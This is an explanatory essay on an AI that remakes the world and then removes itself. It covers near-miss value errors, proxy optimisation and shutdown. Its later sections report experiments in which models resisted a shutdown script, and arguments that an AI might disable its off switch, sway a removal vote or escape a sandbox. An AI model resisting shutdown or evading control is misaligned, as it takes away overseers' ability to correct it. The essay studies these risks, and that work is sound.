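# Irreversible design choices left behind by an AI that removes itself

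## An AI that changes the world and then removes itself

Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should improve the basic conditions of the world and then stop interfering, leaving people to run their own lives. If the AI got something slightly wrong, however, nobody with comparable abilities would remain to fix it. The scenario is hypothetical, and much of the thinking about what would follow comes from essays and fiction.

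"Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, published in January 2009, is one of the clearest pictures of the problem. A man named Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell on Mars. His body is young again, and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back. With him is a withered figure, which is an AI. Its maker wanted it to make people happy and, knowing the old tales about wishes that go wrong, gave it 107 precautions, including a ban on lying and, above all, a ban on tampering with human minds. It then grew into a superintelligence over about three hours and worked out that men and women can't make each other as happy as they might be unless someone alters their minds. Since it couldn't do that, it moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a distant place of their own (readers mostly take this to be Venus), and made a new kind of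 partner for each sex. These partners are conscious people, including the woman in Stephen's cell, who is five minutes old.

The rest of Stephen's new world is rather pleasant. Nobody ages, guards in the air stop lethal violence, and food is easy to gather. The AI expects people to be considerably happier within about a week. But it has provided no industry or fast travel, so Stephen will need decades to reach his wife, and the AI tells him that she won't wait. He asks it to die. Roughly 89.8% of humanity has already asked for the same, and one of the 107 precautions makes the AI disappear when that reaches 90%. Moments later it is gone, and everything it did stays in place.

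That precaution works as written. It is a removal switch, which ends the AI's activity but leaves what the AI has already done unchanged. It might have been a good safeguard against an AI that was still planning its worst act, but here the act was over before the count reached 90%. Stephen needed a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the world or part of it, and nobody had provided for one.

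The AI's withdrawal is the lasting end of its activity in the world. The exit rule is the condition that triggers withdrawal, here the 90% count. The lasting design is everything the AI changed that remains in force afterwards, here the habitat, the guards, the repaired bodies and the new people. A change is irreversible if those who remain cannot undo it, or if undoing it would be too difficult or harmful in practice. Stephen's situation is mixed by this test. He can probably travel home one day, but his marriage may not be recoverable, and nobody can undo the existence of the new partners without killing them.

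The AI's goal matches what people value in most respects but is badly wrong in a few, which makes it a near-miss value error. Several readers commented under the story that they would prefer the AI's world to the present one.

### Why anyone would want the AI to leave

This AI would not have put things right if it had stayed. It tells Stephen that it can predict every argument he will make and knows how people would have wished it to be different, but that its maker never programmed it to care. A corrigible AI accepts both correction and shutdown by people without resisting or manipulating them. This one accepts only shutdown, so Stephen may well be better off without it. An AI that would listen is a harder case, because the argument for its leaving has to rest on something other than fear of what it might do next.

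Yudkowsky had offered such an argument earlier the same month in *Free to Optimize*, which begins with courts. He had assumed that judges follow precedent out of respect for the past, which seemed silly to him because later judges know more. He was surprised to learn the standard rationale, which is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what a court will do. A judge who looked for the best possible outcome in every case would leave everyone else less able to look after their own affairs.

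Yudkowsky then treats help from a superintelligence in the same way. To steer one's life is to push the future towards outcomes one prefers, and a helper pushes in roughly the same direction. Human helpers are not very good at this, so they leave plenty for the person to do, but a superintelligence might leave nothing. He worries that its help may be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her, or that people may rely on it so much that they stop trying, as some children do who grow up with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. Pretending that no help was coming wouldn't solve the problem, even if the AI could fool everyone, because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

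The essay's main example is about money. An AI forecasts that a woman, without help, will earn $999,750 (the sex is incidental). It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On a simple count she made 99.975% of the money and the AI supplied 0.025%, which looks like very light interference. But suppose she had been the sort of person who would do no work at all. The AI would have forecast that too, and would have handed her the whole million. If *e* stands for her earnings, anywhere below the target, the AI's gift is 1,000,000 − *e*, and her total is

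(1,000,000 − *e*) + *e* = 1,000,000.

Her total no longer depends on her own effort. If an AI instead had a general policy of giving her a flat $1,000,000, her total would be 1,000,000 + *e*, or $1,999,750, and each dollar she earned would add a dollar to it. This gift is four thousand times as large, but it leaves her with more control over how things turn out.

Yudkowsky also considers objections. One is that the first AI had already given her $250 and left, so if she had then done nothing, she would have had only $250. The reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the chooser would do. Anyone who thinks the choice matters in that puzzle should think it matters here too, because the AI would have given her more if she had been going to idle. A second objection is that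 she now seems to care about the AI's private reasoning, since she would welcome a gift that came from one line of thought and resent an identical gift that came from another. Yudkowsky accepts this because people sometimes care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler version, based on how the AI would have acted if she had worked more or less hard. That seems to be a better measure, because it concerns the AI's conduct across possible cases and doesn't depend on a preference about its inner workings.

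The AI in the example leaves, but her total is still fixed, so departure alone doesn't give people back control of their lives. An AI could forecast every life in detail, arrange the world so that each one turned out as it had planned, and then delete itself. It would have steered those lives about as thoroughly as an AI that stayed. For withdrawal to do what its supporters hope, the changes the AI makes beforehand have to be general rather than tailored to individuals.

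Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and exploit, and otherwise free of "meddling gods". He compares this to how people treat gravity. They don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes, because they understand how it works and know that it has no exceptions. He says this may not be the best form of help, but any alternative should be at least as good, unless his proposal has a terrible flaw he has missed. His later summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, emphasises a good initial choice of rules, with no pressure on individual lives afterwards, but an AI that has removed itself can't revisit that choice.

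Later papers raise similar worries about help for different reasons. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI that does what its users intend can wear down their capacity to act for themselves, and that people could not grow in a world without mistakes. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who gladly let an AI choose their dinner, their job and their vote because deciding is tiring. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a feedback effect in which people form their skills and habits in a world that already contains the AI, so the abilities a later system finds in them are partly the product of earlier systems. None of this is evidence about life with a superintelligence, which nobody has experienced. But it suggests that the longer an AI stays, the less practised people will be at acting for themselves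 when it leaves, while an AI that leaves early gives them less time to notice its mistakes.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea of a few improved rules goes back further than these essays. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people were better placed to judge. In his starting example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his decision without giving him what he wants. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this distinction to everyone. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. CEV is meant as a starting procedure, and much of its purpose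 is to find out what humanity would want to replace it with.

In 2004, Yudkowsky guessed that the result might include a small set of universal background rules, meaning regularities like those of nature rather than laws that a court enforces. Ageing is one such rule of the present world, and he would be glad to see it go. He thought people should be able to learn the whole set in a reasonable time and use it to predict and manipulate their surroundings. But in the same text he refused to write such rules into the AI's starting program, because they were guesses, added complexity, and often had "a one-way aspect", since they would be harder to remove than to add.

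CEV doesn't require the AI to delete itself. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having such a system, it would replace itself with something they wanted or shut down in an orderly way, but it might equally stay for a while. Yudkowsky speaks of a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, and of emergency first aid that leaves humanity's own work to humanity, with direct voting taking over once people are ready. He also describes how the system should respond to its own errors: "If we scream, the rules change". In "Failed Utopia #4-2", people scream, but the AI vanishes and the rules stay the same. CEV can fix mistakes only while it is still running or has a successor that can take over the job, so an AI that shut down because it misread humanity's wishes could not correct that mistake.

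### Four forms of withdrawal

An AI can stop acting in the world in several ways, and they leave different agents able to change the lasting design.

Deletion destroys the program and all its copies. People and any other minds the AI created can still act, but only with their own abilities. They could try to build a second superintelligence if the design has left them the means, though Stephen's neighbours will have to reinvent technology first. The story's ending reads most naturally as deletion because the exit rule counts requests for the AI's death, although Stephen sees only an empty cell.

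Dormancy leaves the AI intact and inactive. In the 2004 essay, a young AI that finds humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. A suspended AI can act again if something wakes it, so a great deal depends on who can wake it. If people still can, it may be able to repair its errors for them. An AI that wakes itself when things go wrong must keep some part of itself watching, so it hasn't fully withdrawn. Once awake, the AI also has the same values that produced the error, and it may find nothing to repair.

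An AI that departs continues to exist and act somewhere else, perhaps around another star. It keeps all its abilities and could return whenever its goals gave it a reason to, but people could not compel it to. Unless they can reach it and it answers, their practical position is close to what it would be if the AI had been deleted. However, people who know that the AI still exists, whether far away or dormant under a mountain, may keep half expecting a rescue, and that expectation is the second of the dangers in *Free to Optimize*. Deletion removes the expectation, provided people believe that the AI was deleted. This is an advantage of deletion, but deletion also makes rescue impossible.

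In the last form, reduction to fixed rules, the AI turns itself into machinery that keeps the new rules going and no longer deliberates about them. This form most closely matches the comparison with gravity. The machinery still acts, as the guards in the story do when they stop a killing, but only people can reconsider whether it should. A reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that the reduction would work. The reader argued that the improvements people care about are complicated underneath and that the rules might need intelligence to run them, so people would end up living under a fairly friendly alien mind. Guards against lethal violence, for example, have to tell an attack from surgery. Someone replied in the same discussion that judges are complicated too, and people predict them well enough by thinking as a judge would. That helps only while the mind behind the rules resembles a human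 one, and the person replying conceded that minds smarter than human would be less predictable.

If the reader was right, some withdrawals will be incomplete and leave a caretaker, a limited AI that keeps running to maintain the design. *31 Laws of Fun* allows for something like this, since it holds that powerful AIs can probably exist without being sentient or meddlesome. If people are left an override, meaning any power to suspend, amend or reverse part of the design, a caretaker could also carry out their decisions. The original AI would then have to get the caretaker right too before removing itself.

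Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a mildly superhuman AI that would eventually hand over control to a more intelligent AI. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Goertzel compares it to a nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. It would have a mandate to cede control within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever and so would presumably never leave. The temporary nanny's successor would be capable of repairing its mistakes, but would do so only if its own values led it to count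 them as mistakes.

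## How a small error in the AI's values ends up in the world it builds

A mistake in an AI's values harms nobody until the AI acts on it. An AI that rebuilds the basic conditions of the world acts on the mistake everywhere at once, and the results remain part of the world's design after the AI withdraws. How bad this is depends partly on the kind of mistake and partly on how much the AI had rebuilt before it stopped.

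### Kinds of near-miss error

The simplest kind of error is a value that the AI's makers left out. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV represents human value as a sum of components, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, which stand for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Suppose somebody tries to program an AI with Ten Commandments. Even if this gives it rough copies of the first ten components, V1 to V10, the AI still has nothing that corresponds to U11 through U245, so it will disregard them completely. Yudkowsky's example is *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect human life and keep people from pain and distress, but care nothing for liberty.

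The ten copies may be faulty too. V1 won't quite match U1, and an AI that has every component can still make wrong trade-offs by weighing one incorrectly against another. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, where true value is a weighted sum α*x* + β*y*. Nobody knows the weights, so the designer settles for *x* + *y*.

A safeguard can also cause the failure when most of the goal is sound. In "Failed Utopia #4-2", the AI exactly obeyed a sensible ban on changing minds, but the ban led it to separate men and women instead.

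Finally, the AI may have the right goal but a mistaken belief about people. It might expect them to get used to some change within a week when they never will. An AI whose goal is to make people happy has a reason to find and correct this kind of mistake, because the mistake keeps it from achieving that goal. It has no such reason to add a value that was never in its goal. Early withdrawal is therefore especially harmful when the error is a mistaken belief, because the AI might have corrected it if it had stayed a few more years.

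An AI could avoid all of these errors and still copy a mistake that people are making. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in society's moral blind spots. This could happen if an AI wrote those values into the world's basic rules and then left.

Yudkowsky doesn't think such near misses are the likely outcome. He thinks anyone careless enough to choose ten principles for an AI would probably botch the engineering too, and the AI would kill everyone. A near miss could happen only if somebody had already solved the harder technical problems. But he also complained in 2004 that no other proposal he had seen for an AI's morality included an escape clause in case its principles turned out to be wrong.

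### What happens to a value that the AI's goal omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study omitted values. The model describes the world by *L* attributes, and *U*, the true value to people, rises whenever any attribute rises. Because resources are limited, a cost function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. No attribute *i* can fall below its floor, *b*ᵢ.

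People in the model can change the world only through the AI. They give it a proxy objective, meaning a goal it pursues in place of what they actually value. The proxy depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The AI then moves the world continuously from its starting state towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

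This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be quite comfortable. The second theorem concerns how bad things can get, and it relies on a condition called compactness. For any level of value *u*, the set of feasible world states worth at least *u* must be compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

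If this holds for every *u*, then for any proxy of the kind described, any attribute it omits, and any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation takes true value down to that level or below. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the AI can fully optimise while true value keeps coming back up to a fixed level. The condition holds, for example, when *U* and *C* are sums of separate terms, each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to its cost, and no attribute ever becomes almost free.

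Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, for which they also assume that *U* and *C* are smooth and have suitable curvature. The first is to limit the AI's impact. If the AI keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly when the omitted ones are fixed, then any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. This is difficult because the AI must leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

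The other remedy is continued human input. At regular intervals, a person looks at the world and sends the AI either a new proxy or an OFF signal. This isn't enough by itself. An AI might destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe message would be an immediate OFF, which achieves nothing. The remedy therefore also assumes that the AI doesn't waste resources. The person can then name the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, let the AI work on them briefly, and revise the list. True value rises at each step until the top attributes matter equally by this measure, provided that the AI doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Combining human input with limited impact leads to the best state available.

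The only way to restore a lost attribute is to give a better proxy to an AI that is still working, and an AI that has withdrawn can't receive one. The OFF signal wouldn't help either, because in the model it removes the AI only by setting the rate of change to zero, which leaves the world where the AI had taken it.

### Where the AI stops

A small invented example shows how much depends on the moment of withdrawal. Suppose that people value health (*x*₁), comfort (*x*₂) and liberty (*x*₃), and that

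true value = ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ + ln *x*₃,

where ln is the natural logarithm. It climbs steeply when the amount is small and slowly when it is large, so each good has diminishing returns. The three amounts can total at most 30, and liberty can't go below 0.01. The AI's proxy is ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂, which omits liberty.

The world starts at (2, 2, 10), with 16 units of resources idle. Suppose the AI uses the idle units first and takes from liberty only when they run out.

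| Health, comfort, liberty | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 10) | 1.39 | 3.69 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| (12.5, 12.5, 5) | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| (14.5, 14.5, 1) | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| (14.995, 14.995, 0.01) | 5.42 | 0.81 |

An AI that withdrew at (10, 10, 10) would leave people the best world that 30 units can provide. If the same AI, with the same error in its values, continued until it had nothing left to gain, it would leave them a world worth 0.81, which is worse than the one they had before it arrived.

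The proxy score rises throughout, so it gives the AI no reason to stop where true value is highest. Most of the damage comes late. Between the last two rows of the table, the proxy gains only 0.07 while true value falls by 4.54. An AI that maximizes the proxy therefore does far more harm than one that stops just short of the maximum.

The proxy was a good one at first. One more unit of a good adds about 1/*x* to true value, which at the start is 0.5 for health and for comfort but only 0.1 for liberty, so anyone limited to two attributes would have left liberty out. At (10, 10, 10), one more unit of any of the three adds the same amount, and from then on liberty adds the most. A person still in charge of the proxy would switch the AI off at that point.

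Limited impact works perfectly here only because liberty happened to start at its ideal amount. If the AI has to keep liberty at 10, it stops at (10, 10, 10) on its own. If liberty had started at 2, the AI would have ended at (14, 14, 2), worth 5.97. That is a large improvement, but it leaves people with rather little liberty.

The example is analogous to the theorem but isn't strictly covered by it, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define *U* for all real amounts, and logarithms are defined only for positive ones.

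### Is value really so fragile?

It is easy to read too much into the theorem. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The main theorem is also less surprising as one reviewer restated it, which was roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

Neth objects that the theorem only shows that optimising a proxy would be terrible if the floor were low enough, and it may not be. In the example above, any floor for liberty higher than about 0.18 leaves people better off than they were at the start, even if the AI optimises the proxy as far as it can. He also points out that compactness rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. This is a strange exclusion, since proxies can also fail when the worst possible outcome is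 only moderately bad.

He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible world in which it is at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this means that an AI which optimises the proxy fully will leave people worse off than before. The logarithm example meets the condition, because no feasible amount of health and comfort makes up for having only 0.01 of liberty. This seems to be the better argument, because it doesn't assume unlimited badness, only that the world already contains something people couldn't do without and the AI's goal omits.

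Both versions assume that the world is already divided into the things people care about. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined what a formal model would need in order to test the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction, without taking a position on the claim itself. One requirement is that concepts such as "human" or "happy" must not be basic ingredients of the model, because the model also has to capture how hard they are to define. In the example, liberty is a basic ingredient. An AI could include liberty in its goal and still have the wrong idea of what it is, and this kind of model can't show how often that would happen or how much harm it would do.

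Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, raised a different doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). People who argue that value is fragile usually imagine removing one component entirely and show that the result is awful. Grace replies that this tells us little about smaller distortions, which are more likely in a system that has learned from a lot of data. For example, a human face without a nose looks terrible, but programs trained to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

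The logarithm example supports her. If the proxy includes liberty but gives it half the correct weight, the AI ends at (12, 12, 6), worth 6.76, which is close to the best possible 6.91. With a tenth of the correct weight, the result is still 5.68. People end up worse off than they began only when the weight falls to about a hundredth of the correct one, which gives 3.50. In this example, a wrong trade-off therefore does much less harm than an omission, even when the weight is wrong by a factor of ten.

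Her argument is less reassuring about an AI that changes the basic conditions of life. Programs can learn about noses because there are millions of faces to learn from. Nobody has examples of people who have stopped ageing or lived for centuries under rules that a superintelligence designed, so something that matters only in those conditions could be missing from the data.

### One flaw in an otherwise good world

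Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a world with plenty of everything on the usual list could easily fall far short of what was possible. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and they use gambles to compare values. If a 50–50 gamble between a near-best future and early extinction is better than the certainty of some other future, then the near-best future is more than twice as good as that other one. In their view, only a narrow range of futures is mostly great.

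They suggest treating a future's value as the product of many factors, so a future can score well on average and still be poor overall. For example, if there are ten factors scored from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented), and nine are perfect but the tenth is 0.1, the average is 0.91 but the product is only 0.1. Even ten factors at 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, which falls short of a mostly great future.

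Flaws of that size may be easy to make. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others, on a restored Earth where animals hardly suffer. They then consider how such a future could still go wrong. If total wellbeing is what counts, it may contain far too little, because a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system. People might own digital minds as they own software today, or might give them the vote and soon find that those minds control everything. They might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a future full of blissful "happiness machines" would lose almost all the value it could have had, but if only experience matters, it would be wasteful to fill the future with rich human lives instead.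 The people living in such a world might not notice what was wrong, so they might never complain.

An AI that improves the world once and leaves can't stay neutral on every moral question. If it ends ageing, it affects how many people there will be and how long they live. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first wave of space settlement will claim essentially all the resources anyone will ever be able to reach. An AI that shared these out before it left would have made one of the largest decisions in history, and different allocations would be catastrophic under different moral views.

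The best objection comes from diminishing returns. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitive, since it implies that we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would surely refuse the gamble. They would take the common-sense utopia and give up the other galaxies, which suggests that, for them, improvements to an already very good world matter less and less. Suppose, for example, that the value of a future with *n* billion happy people is *n*/(*n* + 10). The common-sense utopia has *n* = 100, so it already achieves about 91% of the maximum possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that an easygoing view is surprisingly hard to specify, and that most plausible views, including those on which value has an upper limit, turn out to be fussy about what it takes to reach eutopia.

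The objection is strong when an error makes the world too small, but much weaker when the world lacks something. Every good in the logarithm example has diminishing returns, so each unit matters more as it becomes scarcer, which is why losing liberty does so much harm. An AI that left people with plenty of everything in only one solar system may have done most of the good it could, but the same reasoning doesn't excuse one that took away their liberty.

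A future can lose most of the possible value without being miserable. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Even with all its harm and pain removed, our own world might have only such a fraction.

### Can a near miss be worse than a complete miss?

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that some AIs with almost the right values could be worse than one with entirely wrong values. The standard example of entirely wrong values is an AI that cares only about making paperclips and doesn't value minds for their own sake. An AI that almost shares human values might fill the universe with minds, and if it gets something wrong about them, astronomical numbers of them could suffer.

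In the SignFlip scenario, an AI contains a perfect description of what humanity values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI brings about the worst world it can. In the MisconfiguredMinds scenario, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of creatures with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Their suffering is far less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

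Something similar happened during the 2016 US presidential election. When asked about a suspicious email to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, a campaign worker meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The typo helped hackers get Podesta's emails, while a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

Tomasik's argument depends on how much worse the future could get. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Giving an AI a concern about suffering can then remove only that millionth, but an AI with the sign of that concern flipped would produce all the rest. On this deliberately crude calculation, the concern does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million. Tomasik also expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as people do more research on aligning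 AI, because an AI built with no such research would have values far from human ones, while perfect research would make them match exactly.

He raises good objections to his own argument. Engineers can protect against flipped signs with error-correcting memory, sanity checks and independent teams. A near-miss AI might also know enough about human values to avoid creating the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if the results were useful. He says he has no firm opinion on which AI is worse overall.

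His conclusion also requires a different kind of error from the omissions discussed earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, so nothing like SignFlip can happen in their model. In the logarithm example, an AI that cared about something else entirely and wanted the same resources would push health, comfort and liberty all down to 0.01 (supposing that they share that floor), for a true value of about −13.8. The near miss ended at 0.81, so although omitting one value is bad, in this example it is much better than omitting them all.

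MisconfiguredMinds is the more worrying case for an AI that withdraws, because the badly made minds would still exist after it left, and the people who remained would have to treat them, live alongside them or kill them. An AI with a flipped sign would at least stop making things worse when it left.

### Readers who liked the failed utopia

All of these arguments assume that there is some fact about what the AI got wrong, but the response to "Failed Utopia #4-2" suggests that people might not agree on it. Several readers thought Stephen's new world was good enough, or even an amazing improvement on this one. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected that some of them were being contrary, and asked whether women would be as keen on the matching story about Stephen's wife. Other readers were appalled, and one pointed out that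 even a five-year-old would ask about friends of the opposite sex. A reader who said he loved his wife a lot doubted that he would wish the AI dead for moving them to separate planets. He concluded that it must have done something much worse, perhaps to the children, to make nearly 90% of humanity want it gone.

Comments under a short story are poor evidence of what people would feel if this happened to them. Readers may also disagree partly because they compare the AI's world with different things. Neth separates the value lost relative to the best available world from the value lost relative to the world as it was. In the logarithm example, these losses are 6.10 and 2.88. Two readers could both be right if one sees no loss in Mars compared with a world where everybody ages and dies, and the other sees an enormous loss compared with what the same AI could have done.

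Others disagree about the values themselves, such as how much a marriage matters compared with a body that never ages. Moorhouse and MacAskill list religious, environmentalist, socialist and other views on which the present world is a moral catastrophe, for different reasons. The AI's withdrawal wouldn't settle those arguments. When Stephen's AI vanished, roughly a tenth of humanity had not asked it to die. Some of them may have liked what it did and would see any attempt to reverse it as the real mistake.

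## How the AI decides when to leave

Stephen's AI disappears as soon as the count reaches 90%. Many people who study AI risk would find that surprising, because an AI can't pursue a goal once it is off, so it usually has a reason to stay on. Even an AI that leaves willingly may do so at the wrong time or leave copies of itself behind.

### Why an AI might refuse to leave

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes at length. A machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. If it is clever enough to see this, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same is true of a machine that has to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point, arguing that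 some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals. Staying in operation seems to be one of them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that much less follows from the benefit of staying on than people suppose. One of an AI's goals might be to respect what people want, and that could outweigh the benefit. Thorstad also asks whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an AI that still resisted would need rather particular ones, and anyone who expects such resistance has to show that AIs are likely to have them.

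Thorstad makes a similar reply to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left unpressed. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he asks. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request gives the agent new evidence, since people who urgently want it off may know of a danger. An agent that cares about human wishes will also dislike ignoring them.

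Thorstad thinks the existing experimental evidence is thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once they had the information needed to shut themselves down. No model in these tests was about to do serious harm, so the results provide little evidence about how an AI would behave if it were.

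Thorstad's criticism seems right about the general argument. It is less reassuring about a near-miss value error, because respect for people's requests could be what the AI's goal lacks. Such an AI might also cause harm well short of an existential catastrophe, in which case its other goals would be less likely to give it a reason to stop.

### Leaving when the task is finished

Russell's machine has no obvious reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, but an AI told to leave when it finishes a limited task might still never leave. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) explains why. Suppose an AI wants to make at least a thousand paperclips, maximises its expected score, and never assigns zero probability to any possible event. Once it has made a million paperclips, it may be 99.999% sure of success, but it can still gain a little by making more or by checking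 again. If its goal is exactly a thousand, it has no reason to make more, but it could still go on counting them. A deadline may help, but only if the AI is sure what time it is.

An engineer could tell the AI to leave once it is, say, 99.9% sure that its task is done. Its exit would then depend on its own estimate, so an AI that misunderstood its task would finish the wrong one and leave. If the exit rule stops only the original program, the AI might also leave behind the equipment it built to check its work, or a copy of itself that keeps checking.

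The outcome also depends on the AI's target. In the earlier example with health, comfort and liberty, the AI would leave people a very good world if its task ended at a proxy score of 4.6, and a terrible one if it had to reach the maximum.

Another idea is to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs on a grid, and to collect as many coins as they can in either. These agents have no reason to resist shutdown to gain more time. Thorstad objects that extra time is often worth having. In one of his examples, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins, but the indifferent agent often takes the short run, however many coins it misses. An AI like this might be as willing to leave when a change to the world is half finished as when it is complete.

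### Leaving after a popular vote

A vote takes the decision away from the AI, but the AI may still influence the result. Under the story's 90% rule, it could stay forever by keeping slightly more than a tenth of people content. A lower threshold would make the AI easier to remove, but would also let a smaller group deprive everyone else of its help. The AI could also change the electorate by creating new people who can vote. A superintelligence that wanted to stay would presumably be very persuasive.

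The ballot also has no option for voters who want the AI to repair its work before it leaves. Some who hate what it has done might vote to keep it in the hope of repairs, while others might vote it out without realising that its changes would stay. Unless the rule requires otherwise, all the machinery remains after the vote, including any subordinate AIs that run it.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

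Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. People put obstacles in its way and remove them in return for useful work. For example, they might lock its off button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and promise to unlock the safe once the AI has done enough. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which is much better than using its new skill against people. The AI therefore leaves either when people decide it has done enough or when it can get past the obstacles itself.

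Conitzer develops this with two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so an AI with any ability that would worry its makers could escape it and reach a simple off button just outside. The outer one is as strong as the makers can build. The AI's main goal is to press the button quickly and without otherwise affecting the world, and it helps people only if it can't press the button.

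This may be a sensible precaution during development, but it doesn't suit an AI that is meant to improve the world and then leave. An AI that could end ageing could probably open the safe too, in which case it would shut down at once and people would go on ageing. Goldstein and Robinson would regard that as a safe failure, and they admit that suitable obstacles might not exist for a superintelligence. Even if people found an obstacle that held, the AI would care about its work only as a way of getting released, so a world that merely looked finished would serve its purpose just as well.

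The AI might also make many changes to the world before it shuts down. Conitzer worries that it could reshape the world so that its shutdown plan couldn't fail, or build other AIs to make sure it was really gone. If it had earlier been trained to always complete every objective, it might delay shutting down until it had also finished the secondary task, making major changes to the world along the way. People could also come to depend on an AI that had tried for years to shut down and then succeeded.

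Another problem is that an AI that has to earn its release might build specialised AIs to speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would worry about its helpers' goals, just as its makers worried about its own, and so would probably make them seek shutdown too. This reply isn't very convincing, because an AI that is about to disappear has no stake in what its helpers do afterwards, unless they might stop it from shutting down or switch it on again.

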